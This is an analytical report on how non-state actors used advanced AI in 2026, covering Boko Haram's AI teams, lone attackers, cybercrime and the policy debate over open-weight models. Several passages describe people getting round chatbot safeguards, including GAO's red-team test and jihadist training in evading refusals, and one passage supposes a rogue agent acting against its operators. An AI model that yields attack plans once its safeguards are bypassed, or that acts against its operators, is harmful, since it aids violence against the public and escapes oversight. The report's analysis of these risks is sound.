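# Non-state use of advanced AI and the pressure on governments to respond

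## What is the claim, and who are the actors?

Non-state actors are people, groups and companies that are not part of a government. In 2026 their access to advanced AI became a topic for summits. On 14 May, while President Trump was in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Semafor published the remark alongside senators' arguments for and against such talks. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). By November the plans included a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*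 (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The one that alarmed officials that spring was Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander treat this announcement as the turning point that revived the idea of talks with China. Lawder reported for Reuters that officials worried criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, and that the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to make sure they patched their systems. The Treasury was therefore preparing for hostile users to get hold of the models while also trying to prevent it.

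### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind that double effort runs like this:

1. Capable AI reaches non-state actors.
2. Governments cannot fully prevent this.
3. Some of the resulting use threatens things that governments must protect, such as lives, banks and power supplies.
4. So governments must either build counter-capabilities or keep pace.

The two options in step 4 differ greatly in cost and kind. A counter-capability is any means of preventing, blocking or limiting the harm from a hostile use of AI, and it need not contain any AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists among its examples offline backups, which let an organisation rebuild its computers without paying a ransom, and screening systems that flag dangerous genetic sequences before anyone can order or produce them. Keeping pace means adopting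 AI as capable as what non-state actors use, as soon as they do. A government could accept all four steps and respond with backups and vaccines alone, without adopting any AI. The claim that governments must respond therefore does not by itself show that they must have AI as good as the attackers'.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. It can mean that fear of an attack will push governments to act, or that governments should act. Fear could push them to act even if they shouldn't.

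The claim that capable AI reaches non-state actors can be tested by looking at what they have done with AI so far. Access alone is easy to show. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI and national security, Chan notes that several hundred dollars buys the use of models that outperform all but the best human programmers. It is harder to establish uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do with AI compared with what the same person can do without it. Uplift is large for someone who has never written code and gets a working program from a model, and small for a professional who gets the same program an hour sooner. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have, say, only the internet, on the same task. A criminal's use of a chatbot in a crime is therefore not yet evidence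 of uplift, since the criminal might have managed without it.

Step 2 is the claim that denial of access, meaning government attempts to keep advanced AI out of non-state hands, will always leak. The version worth testing is that enough capability will reach people willing to misuse it for the harm to matter. The literal version, that some capability will get through, is close to trivial, because governments don't fully prevent other crimes, such as burglary, either.

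How much harm that is depends on three quantities, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) multiplies together for the case of catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

In a hypothetical case, groups attempt a certain kind of attack ten times a decade and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a decade. If AI doubles the attempts and triples the success rate, that number rises to 0.6, even though no single attack is worse than before. Defenders can reduce the number of attempts through fear of punishment, the success rate through better locks, and the severity through vaccines or backups. Expected harm is the product of these three factors, so halving any one of them halves it. Non-state use would push a government to respond partly because of this arithmetic and partly because of politics.

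Testing step 4 raises more practical questions. Does defending computer networks require AI as strong as the attacker's? Does countering drones and biological weapons require AI? What could governments do about an AI agent that no one controls? Can one government do any of this alone, and could the response leave people less safe than before?

Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, give a careful version of the case for keeping pace, based on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of defence. Their physical example is a Ukrainian operation in which cheap drones damaged dozens of Russian aircraft. They cite an estimate that the damage came to about seven billion dollars, at least 50,000 times the cost of the attack. They argue that the balance could shift toward the attacker if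 autonomous cyberattacks meet no autonomous defence, but add that it could tilt either way.

They also observe that malicious actors are often among the first to adopt a new technology. States hold back because AI is unreliable and hard to explain, whereas a group that only wants to cause disruption can use a tool that often fails. This is a reason to expect governments to fall behind. But if states are slow because they need tools that work, matching the speed of such groups would mean adopting tools before they work.

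Other governments will be watching too, which can create a security dilemma, where one state's defensive measures look threatening to another and provoke it to arm. In November 2026 Bessent called the technological lead of American AI laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official in Beijing could easily see that lead as a threat and a reason to build faster.

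### Who the actors are

"Non-state actor" covers many kinds of actors, and a measure that works against one kind may do nothing against another. The table gives rough tendencies, and every row has exceptions.

| Actor | Usual aim | Resources | Exposure to punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist and insurgent groups | Political change through violence; insurgents often want territory too | From a handful of people to a small army with its own revenue | High for members within a state's reach, but members ready to die have little to fear |
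| Criminals | Money | From one person with a rented tool to an organised business | Real at home, weak where police forces do not cooperate |
| Lone individuals | Grievance, ideology or notoriety | Savings and a home computer | High, though often only after the act |
| Groups working for a state | The sponsor's aims, sometimes with private profit on the side | Can approach the sponsor's own | Low at home; the sponsor may pay instead |
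| AI companies | Profit, and whatever mission the founders set | The models themselves, data centres, billions in capital | Very high: known addresses, assets and staff |
| AI agents with no one directing them | Whatever goal their instructions or training left them with | Any computers, accounts or money within their reach | None |

The last column matters most for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A state that could bomb its neighbour's capital holds back because the neighbour would bomb its capital in return. This works on an opponent that has something to lose and that the victim can identify. Non-state actors can make this identification, called attribution, difficult. Chan gives the example of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. If the victim is deceived, it retaliates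 against a government that had no part in the attack.

An actor's aims can also limit the damage it seeks. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, so it has some reason not to ruin them. A terrorist group that wants to spread fear has no such reason, and it may want publicity more than physical damage. Rickli and Knappe recall that Islamic State used social media algorithms to spread videos of executions.

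*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sorts cyber attackers into five tiers, from low-skill attackers who work in volume up to operators at the level of a nation-state. If uplift is real, we should see attackers doing the work of a tier above their own. Money is not always enough to move up a tier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* quotes the think tank CNAS, which attributes the limited success of terrorists and lone attackers with biological weapons to the "intrinsic complexity" of building and using them. People fear that AI will lower this kind of barrier.

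Groups that work for a state fit the label "non-state" only loosely. A government may pay a crew of hackers, lend it tools, or leave it alone as long as its victims are foreign. The members hold no government post, but a government may pick their targets and supply their models. If the sponsor builds its own models, the crew can get round any restriction on what AI companies sell. The victim could in principle threaten the sponsor, but would first have to prove the connection, and deniability is a large part of what the sponsor gains. An impressive attack by a state-backed group is therefore weak evidence of what non-state actors can do by themselves. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, thinks the line between state and non-state is blurred well beyond these groups, because models, data, skilled people and cloud services all cross borders, and private companies and individual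 developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use.

AI companies belong on this list alongside terrorists because they have the capability before anyone else and decide who gets it next. When Anthropic held Mythos back, it set up a programme to help selected organisations harden their systems against the attacks the model made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. A government's export office usually makes such decisions about weapons.

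An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Given a destination and a budget, it might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay. Rickli and Knappe point out that today's agents still pursue broad goals that humans set, so a person or company is normally responsible for each one. A rogue AI agent would be one that acts against its operators' wishes and that no one can reliably stop. Because it would not be a person, group or company, a government that faced one would have nobody to arrest or threaten.

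### How far state control reaches

People use AI outside state control when no government can reliably see, prevent or stop what they do with it. A government may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, police may learn of a misuse from the victim a month later and still be unable to prevent the next one. Control also depends on which government is trying, because an order from Washington binds a company in San Francisco but not one in Hangzhou.

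Control is tightest when a model stays on its developer's own servers. The developer keeps the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds), and customers only send requests and receive answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several degrees of such access. Some customers can use a model only through an app, others can build it into their own software, and some can train it further. Each degree gives customers more freedom, but in all of them the company can monitor use, correct a fault for everyone at once and close an account. A government with authority over the company can order it to do these things.

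On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national, in a directive that it did not make public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind, and traces it to concern about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the ban on 30 June after the company added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.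 However, MacCarthy and Schonander, writing two weeks later, describe Mythos 5 as still open only to approved American users. A government can therefore shut off a frontier model within a day if the company is within its jurisdiction and the government is willing to cut off many harmless users.

An open-weight model has no such switch, because its developer has published the weights and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. Users can remove the safeguards much more easily than with a closed model, and nobody can recall the copies. Websites that host models can take one down, which hinders casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated users can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the spread of risk after a release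 international and irreversible.

Governments keep some control even over the use of open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive hardware, and if a user rents it from a cloud company, a government can question the company, which has billing records. A smaller model on a private computer creates no such records, so it best fits the phrase "outside state control". Theft could move a closed model from the most controlled end of the range to the least controlled overnight, since a thief with its weights could run it without safeguards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public cases of this as of December 2025.

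The ordinary route, waiting for an open-weight model, takes longer. The same assessment put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, an order like the one of June 2026 gives a government some months before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

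## What have non-state actors done with AI so far?

### Boko Haram

Terrorists who use AI have mostly used the same commercial chatbots as everyone else. The most detailed evidence is about Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in north-eastern Nigeria. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

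On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, published a study called *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a title taken from a former commander's remark. The study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees included former commanders and fighters, and came from both main factions of Boko Haram: the Islamic State West Africa Province, which belongs to Islamic State's global network, and its rival, known as JAS. The AI tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

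They described using AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, they asked it to identify captured military equipment, find faults in weapons and improve explosive devices. During operations they asked for tactical adjustments, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. ASIS International reports that the Islamic State faction wanted to get past the trenches around fortified bases, and that others wanted bombs that would kill fewer of their own men. Some also said that AI had helped them improve armed drones. According to HSToday, one former fighter said the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

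Each Boko Haram faction had dedicated AI teams of between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or the team and got answers back. From about 2023, Islamic State operatives trained selected commanders, supplied them with laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught them how to get round a chatbot's refusals. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. A group organised this way keeps its skills when one member dies or defects. According to the study, similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical knowledge across all its branches. This is an inference, as the interviews cover only Boko Haram.

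Interviews like these are good evidence that the practice exists. Members of two rival factions described similar teams and training, which they are unlikely to have invented separately. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) points out that before the interviews, researchers had mostly relied on what such groups left behind in online forums and on Telegram. A team that answers commanders' questions in a camp leaves few traces there. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

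The interviews are much weaker evidence of uplift. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Any armed group that loses 60 men in one attack has a reason to try smaller units, whether or not it uses AI. Boko Haram was also learning from other sources, including foreign trainers and action films, which Ndagi mentions alongside the chatbots in *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says*. Interviewees may credit AI for improvements that came from the trainer who introduced it. Those outside the AI teams knew its advice only second-hand. Interviews also cannot establish what a chatbot answered, or whether the answer made a bomb more powerful.

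The study's stronger claim, as quoted by ASIS International, is that parallel improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed. That may be true, but testing it would require comparing the group's attacks before and after the teams existed, or comparing the group with a similar one that had no AI.

The evidence is also old for this field. Most of the use the interviewees described dates from 2024, and AI companies told The New York Times in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved a great deal since then. The models have also become far more capable, so the evidence could make the present danger look larger or smaller than it is. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, although all the use they reported was conventional.

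### Lone attackers

A person acting alone has no AI team or foreign trainer, so a chatbot could in principle help them more than it would help an organized group. In publicly known cases, the chatbot's role is often small or hard to separate from the influence of other material the attacker read. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle at Christmas 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Before police caught him there, he had discussed the idea with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. The chatbot gave him company and perhaps encouragement, but he did not need AI to attempt an attack with a crossbow.

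On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers had included warnings and contained only information already public on the internet. If that is right, ChatGPT helped him only by saving him some time searching.

The Delhi bombing of November 2025 is a more serious case, but AI's role in it is no clearer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026) reports that, according to Indian investigators' charge sheet, the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building an explosive rocket. But the explosion came from a car, so although the charge sheet is good evidence that he consulted a chatbot, it does little to show that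 the chatbot contributed to the deaths.

Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. The plotters used AI to learn faster, picture how an attack might go and get step-by-step guidance. Part of that increase would have happened even if AI were useless to terrorists, because far more people were using chatbots by 2025. Investigators have probably also become more likely to look at a suspect's chat history.

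### The GAO test

Real cases are messy, so a controlled test is useful. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tried to get commercial chatbots to produce attack plans. It published the results on 18 November in its report *Artificial Intelligence*.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned the four platforms with the most users as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to these scenarios. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that the results appear under the letters A to D, so readers of GAO's summary cannot tell which platform produced which result.

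All four platforms GAO tested produced a plan, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings and two for attacks on the grid, and they named targets, places, times and methods. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them every time with common techniques. Safeguards may have improved since 2024, as the companies claim, but not enough to stop a determined tester in 2026. ASIS International cites another test, by Tech Against Terrorism, in which models refused only 57 percent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

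According to GAO, the information already existed, and the platforms put it together into a plan within hours "rather than weeks or months". The time saved is an estimate, because GAO's summary describes no second team that did the same work with only a search engine. The testers were also professional investigators, and GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Four successes out of four show that it can be done, but they are little evidence of how often an amateur would succeed.

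A workable plan is also only one of several steps toward a completed attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone acting alone has a 50% chance of coming up with a workable plan, a 30% chance of then getting the materials, a 30% chance of building something that works, a 50% chance of escaping notice and a 50% chance of going through with it. Multiplying these gives about a 1.1% chance of a completed attack. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the total rises to about 2%. The risk from that person nearly doubles but remains small, because the physical steps are as hard as before.

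AI could change the other numbers too. A chatbot that helps someone find out why a device failed, as Boko Haram's former members described, improves the attacker's odds at a later step. Quicker planning could also lead to more attempts, since some people who would give up after weeks of reading may persist if planning takes only an afternoon. But an attacker who sets off a chatbot's safeguards may attract attention. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). Each refusal is therefore a little riskier for a real attacker than it was for GAO's investigators, who did not have to worry about the police during their test.

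### Criminals

Computer crime requires few of those physical steps. Someone who steals data and demands money for it can do nearly everything at a keyboard, where AI agents work best. Uplift should therefore appear first in computer crime, and the evidence for it is stronger there than in terrorism.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which data to steal, worked out how much each victim could pay and drafted the demands. This work would normally have taken a team, or taken one person far longer. Anthropic knew about the activity because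 it ran through the company's own service. The harm is less certain, because Anthropic reported what the criminal demanded but not what the victims paid.

A clearer example of uplift is a ransomware seller whom Anthropic described in the same report. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for it on criminal forums, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired its core parts without Claude. If so, Claude moved the seller up a tier of attackers, from being unable to write ransomware to selling it to others. Anthropic did not say how many victims the buyers had.

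Amazon's security team published a larger case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker, apparently motivated by money, had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in just over five weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills and that commercial AI tools had largely compensated for them. The firewalls had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. When the attacker met a better-protected network, they usually moved on to an easier one. AI had greatly increased the number of networks one person could attack, but had helped much less with breaking into well-protected ones.

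Criminals have long impersonated executives by email and telephone, and AI now lets them do so convincingly on video. In March 2025 the finance director of a company in Singapore transferred about $499,000 after a video call with what appeared to be senior executives but were AI-generated fakes. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and went to the bank and the police, who recovered the transferred money with help from colleagues in Hong Kong.

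Laboratories' reports are limited as evidence because the companies see only their own customers, choose which cases to publish, and have a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant. Research on the criminal world as a whole is less alarming. Glazzard and colleagues, citing a 2026 study of cybercrime communities by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, write that criminals' adoption of generative AI has not yet significantly disrupted how cybercrime works. This finding is compatible with the laboratories' reports. Individual criminals can gain a great deal from AI while the business as a whole stays much the same, because rented tools and stolen passwords were already cheap.

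Terrorists could adopt these methods to raise money, as they have adopted methods from organised crime before. Subrahmanian expects AI to help extremist groups more with fraud, such as fake charities and forged documents, than with sophisticated financial schemes. Many of these groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons, but they are usually worse at fraud than full-time fraudsters.

### Operations attributed to states

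Two of the best-known operations are weaker evidence about non-state actors, because investigators attribute them to governments. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

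Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. Its output sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to confirm the story. Even by Anthropic's account, skilled people had built the system around Claude and picked the targets. But the model was a commercial product and most of the hacking tools were ordinary, so a criminal group with good programmers would have found the state's technology easier to match than its patience and purpose.

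The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 was far more costly, at about $6.3 billion. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this was not the most expensive AI attack in history, because the hijacked tool was Binance's own and the other steps required no AI. If he is right, the theft shows the risk to companies of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, but it is weak evidence of how AI helps thieves.

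The two cases suggest that the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much AI contributed. AI did most of the work in the espionage campaign, but few of the attempts succeeded. Billions disappeared at Binance, although people seem to have done most of the work there.

### How much has AI changed terrorism?

Subrahmanian, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects AI to have an "evolutionary rather than transformational" effect on attack planning. AI organises information and tailors it to the user, but much of that information was already online. Attacks often fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or cannot organise the logistics, and a chatbot solves none of these problems. Complicated operations also require trust, money and people who can keep a secret. The likely result is "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level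 actors".

Glazzard and colleagues reach a similar view by asking what makes any technology attractive to terrorists. They reduce earlier lists of desirable features to three: what the tool can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what effect it has on the world. Chatbots are easy to get and use, and they help with producing propaganda and researching targets, but Glazzard and colleagues find little evidence of an effect on the world. Making more propaganda does not persuade more people, particularly when everyone else is producing more content too, and they find no convincing way for prompting a chatbot to lead to a new method of attack. Terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap and reliable. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built a cheap Swiss parking timer into its bombs.

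Neither article could draw on Juelich's study. Glazzard and colleagues published theirs in May 2026, and Subrahmanian's came out on the same day as Juelich's. In a note, Glazzard and colleagues cite an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who thought that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI and had no operational need for it. The timing of the articles somewhat supports the main reply to the sceptics, which is that known cases undercount use.

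In June 2025 an analysis for GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist use of AI in Africa as emerging and showing "little sophistication". It mentioned that Boko Haram's Islamic State faction used AI to edit video and text. If Juelich's interviewees are right, the same faction already had AI teams and had been receiving foreign training for about two years, and experts who looked online had missed both.

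There are other reasons to expect an undercount. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that nobody puts all the relevant information together: companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers have interviews. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw supporters of Islamic State and of far-right groups trading prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may not show up in any of these sources.

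The argument that known cases undercount the real total is convincing about use of AI but much less so about harm, because a terrorist can hide a conversation with a chatbot but can rarely hide a bombing. If AI had made terrorists several times deadlier, the number of attacks and deaths would have risen noticeably, even if nobody knew that AI was responsible. A smaller increase from hidden use could easily go unnoticed, because these numbers vary from year to year for many other reasons.

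Subrahmanian accepts that small gains from AI matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, and Boko Haram is such a group. If an insurgency killed 1,000 people a year and AI made it 10% more effective, it would kill 100 more people a year, even without any new kind of attack. The same 10% would make little difference to a lone attacker who would probably have failed anyway.

The two sides also draw on different precedents. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, but three years later the group was doing so in earnest. Fishman, whose company sells safety services to AI firms, concludes that slow adoption should not reassure us. Glazzard and colleagues point to 2009, when President Obama warned that terrorists could attack with "a few key strokes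 on the computer". They know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Their explanation is that terrorists adopt new means of communication early but new means of attack late. A chatbot is as cheap and easy to use as those means of communication, and Boko Haram was using one to get better at violence with weapons it already had.

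## Can governments keep advanced AI out of non-state hands?

Public services, such as the chatbots that Boko Haram's teams and GAO's investigators used, are the easiest way for non-state actors to get advanced AI. Non-state actors can also download an open-weight model, train a new model on the answers of an existing one, steal a closed model's weights, or pay to train a model from scratch, which costs less every year. A measure that blocks one of these routes often leaves the others open.

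### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the monitoring that comes with a public AI service, but the model's abilities lag behind those of the leading models. A government preparing its defences needs to know how long that lag is.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general ability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates by a research institute, including an average for the first months of 2026.

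Other researchers have measured hacking ability separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security tasks and simulated company networks, and published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's hacking index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public tests with results on eight tests whose questions are secret.

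| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
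| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is probably longer on secret tests, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka's figure of 93 days may also be too low, because it counts only closed models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Three to ten months seems a fair range. According to AISI, the gap in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025, so it had narrowed by the summer of 2026.

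The gap also depends on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. If Chinese developers stopped doing so, the general gap would nearly double to 177 days, the lag of the best American open-weight model. Governments could try to force this by banning open-weight releases. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

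A downloaded model also needs a machine to run on. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A user can rent the hardware, but then a company again has billing records. Users who want to run everything at home have to wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch estimated that lag at a year or less as of August 2025.

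Price is a weaker obstacle. AISI put the cost of one long attack on a simulated network at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse but cost $1.19.

Some open-weight developers may have narrowed the gap with closed models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires only a customer's access to the stronger model and costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. It may pass on some abilities better than others. For example, if a closed model refuses to write attack code, its answers contain little attack code to learn from.

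British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 tasks based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the weak results. If distillation did hold Moonshot back, it did not do so for long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was much better at hacking.

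### What happens as training gets cheaper

Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to show the combined effect of chips that deliver more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation for the same result.

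The access effect is that a given level of performance comes to cost less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders too. Suppose some ability appears once a model is good enough. A large company gets there first, then a smaller one, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large company has far better models.

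Leading AI developers lose their advantage only on tasks where performance is close to its maximum. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy and other developers can catch up.

Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on the danger. The advantage helps a great deal if defenders can use a better model to find software flaws before attackers do. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, for example because it can help design a pathogen, a better model elsewhere may not help the victims. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field where superior AI might not be enough to defend against a weaker model.

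Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put a number on the improvement in algorithms. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At constant hardware prices, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost

$100 million / 6^t

after t years. That is about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. The price reaches $1 million when 6^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. If chips also went on doubling in computation per dollar every two years, as they did between 2006 and 2021, it would take about 2.2 years.

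The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, depending on which family of models they use to calibrate the calculation. At fiftyfold, the price would fall to $1 million in 14 months.

The example also covers only the computation for the final training run. Engineers, data and failed attempts would add to the price, and a newcomer would need to know the better algorithms, which Pilz and colleagues say leading companies increasingly keep secret. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this. They also leave out distilled models, which cost less to develop than the example suggests because they build on computation that someone else paid for.

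A ransomware gang could afford to spend $1 million training a model, but it would have little reason to, because it could have downloaded an equally capable one for free about two years earlier. Cheaper training matters to governments mainly because it lets more companies train such a model, and any one of them can publish the weights.

Meanwhile, the leading companies are getting further ahead. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a developer with a fixed amount of computation gains about 0.3 points a year from better algorithms. The best models have gained 0.55 points a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because the leading companies have also used more computation.

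### Limited release and identity checks

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, which kept it from nearly everyone, including criminals with money and skill. Apart from not building a model, a company can do little more. But one company's decision to limit release doesn't restrict other companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April, according to data from Epoch AI, and AISI counts both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has recorded. That kind of ability therefore reached the market 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, although OpenAI released it with safeguards and monitoring.

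An unmonitored model took longer to catch up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as the version Anthropic announced in April, defenders with early access had a head start of at most seven months over anyone who downloaded Kimi.

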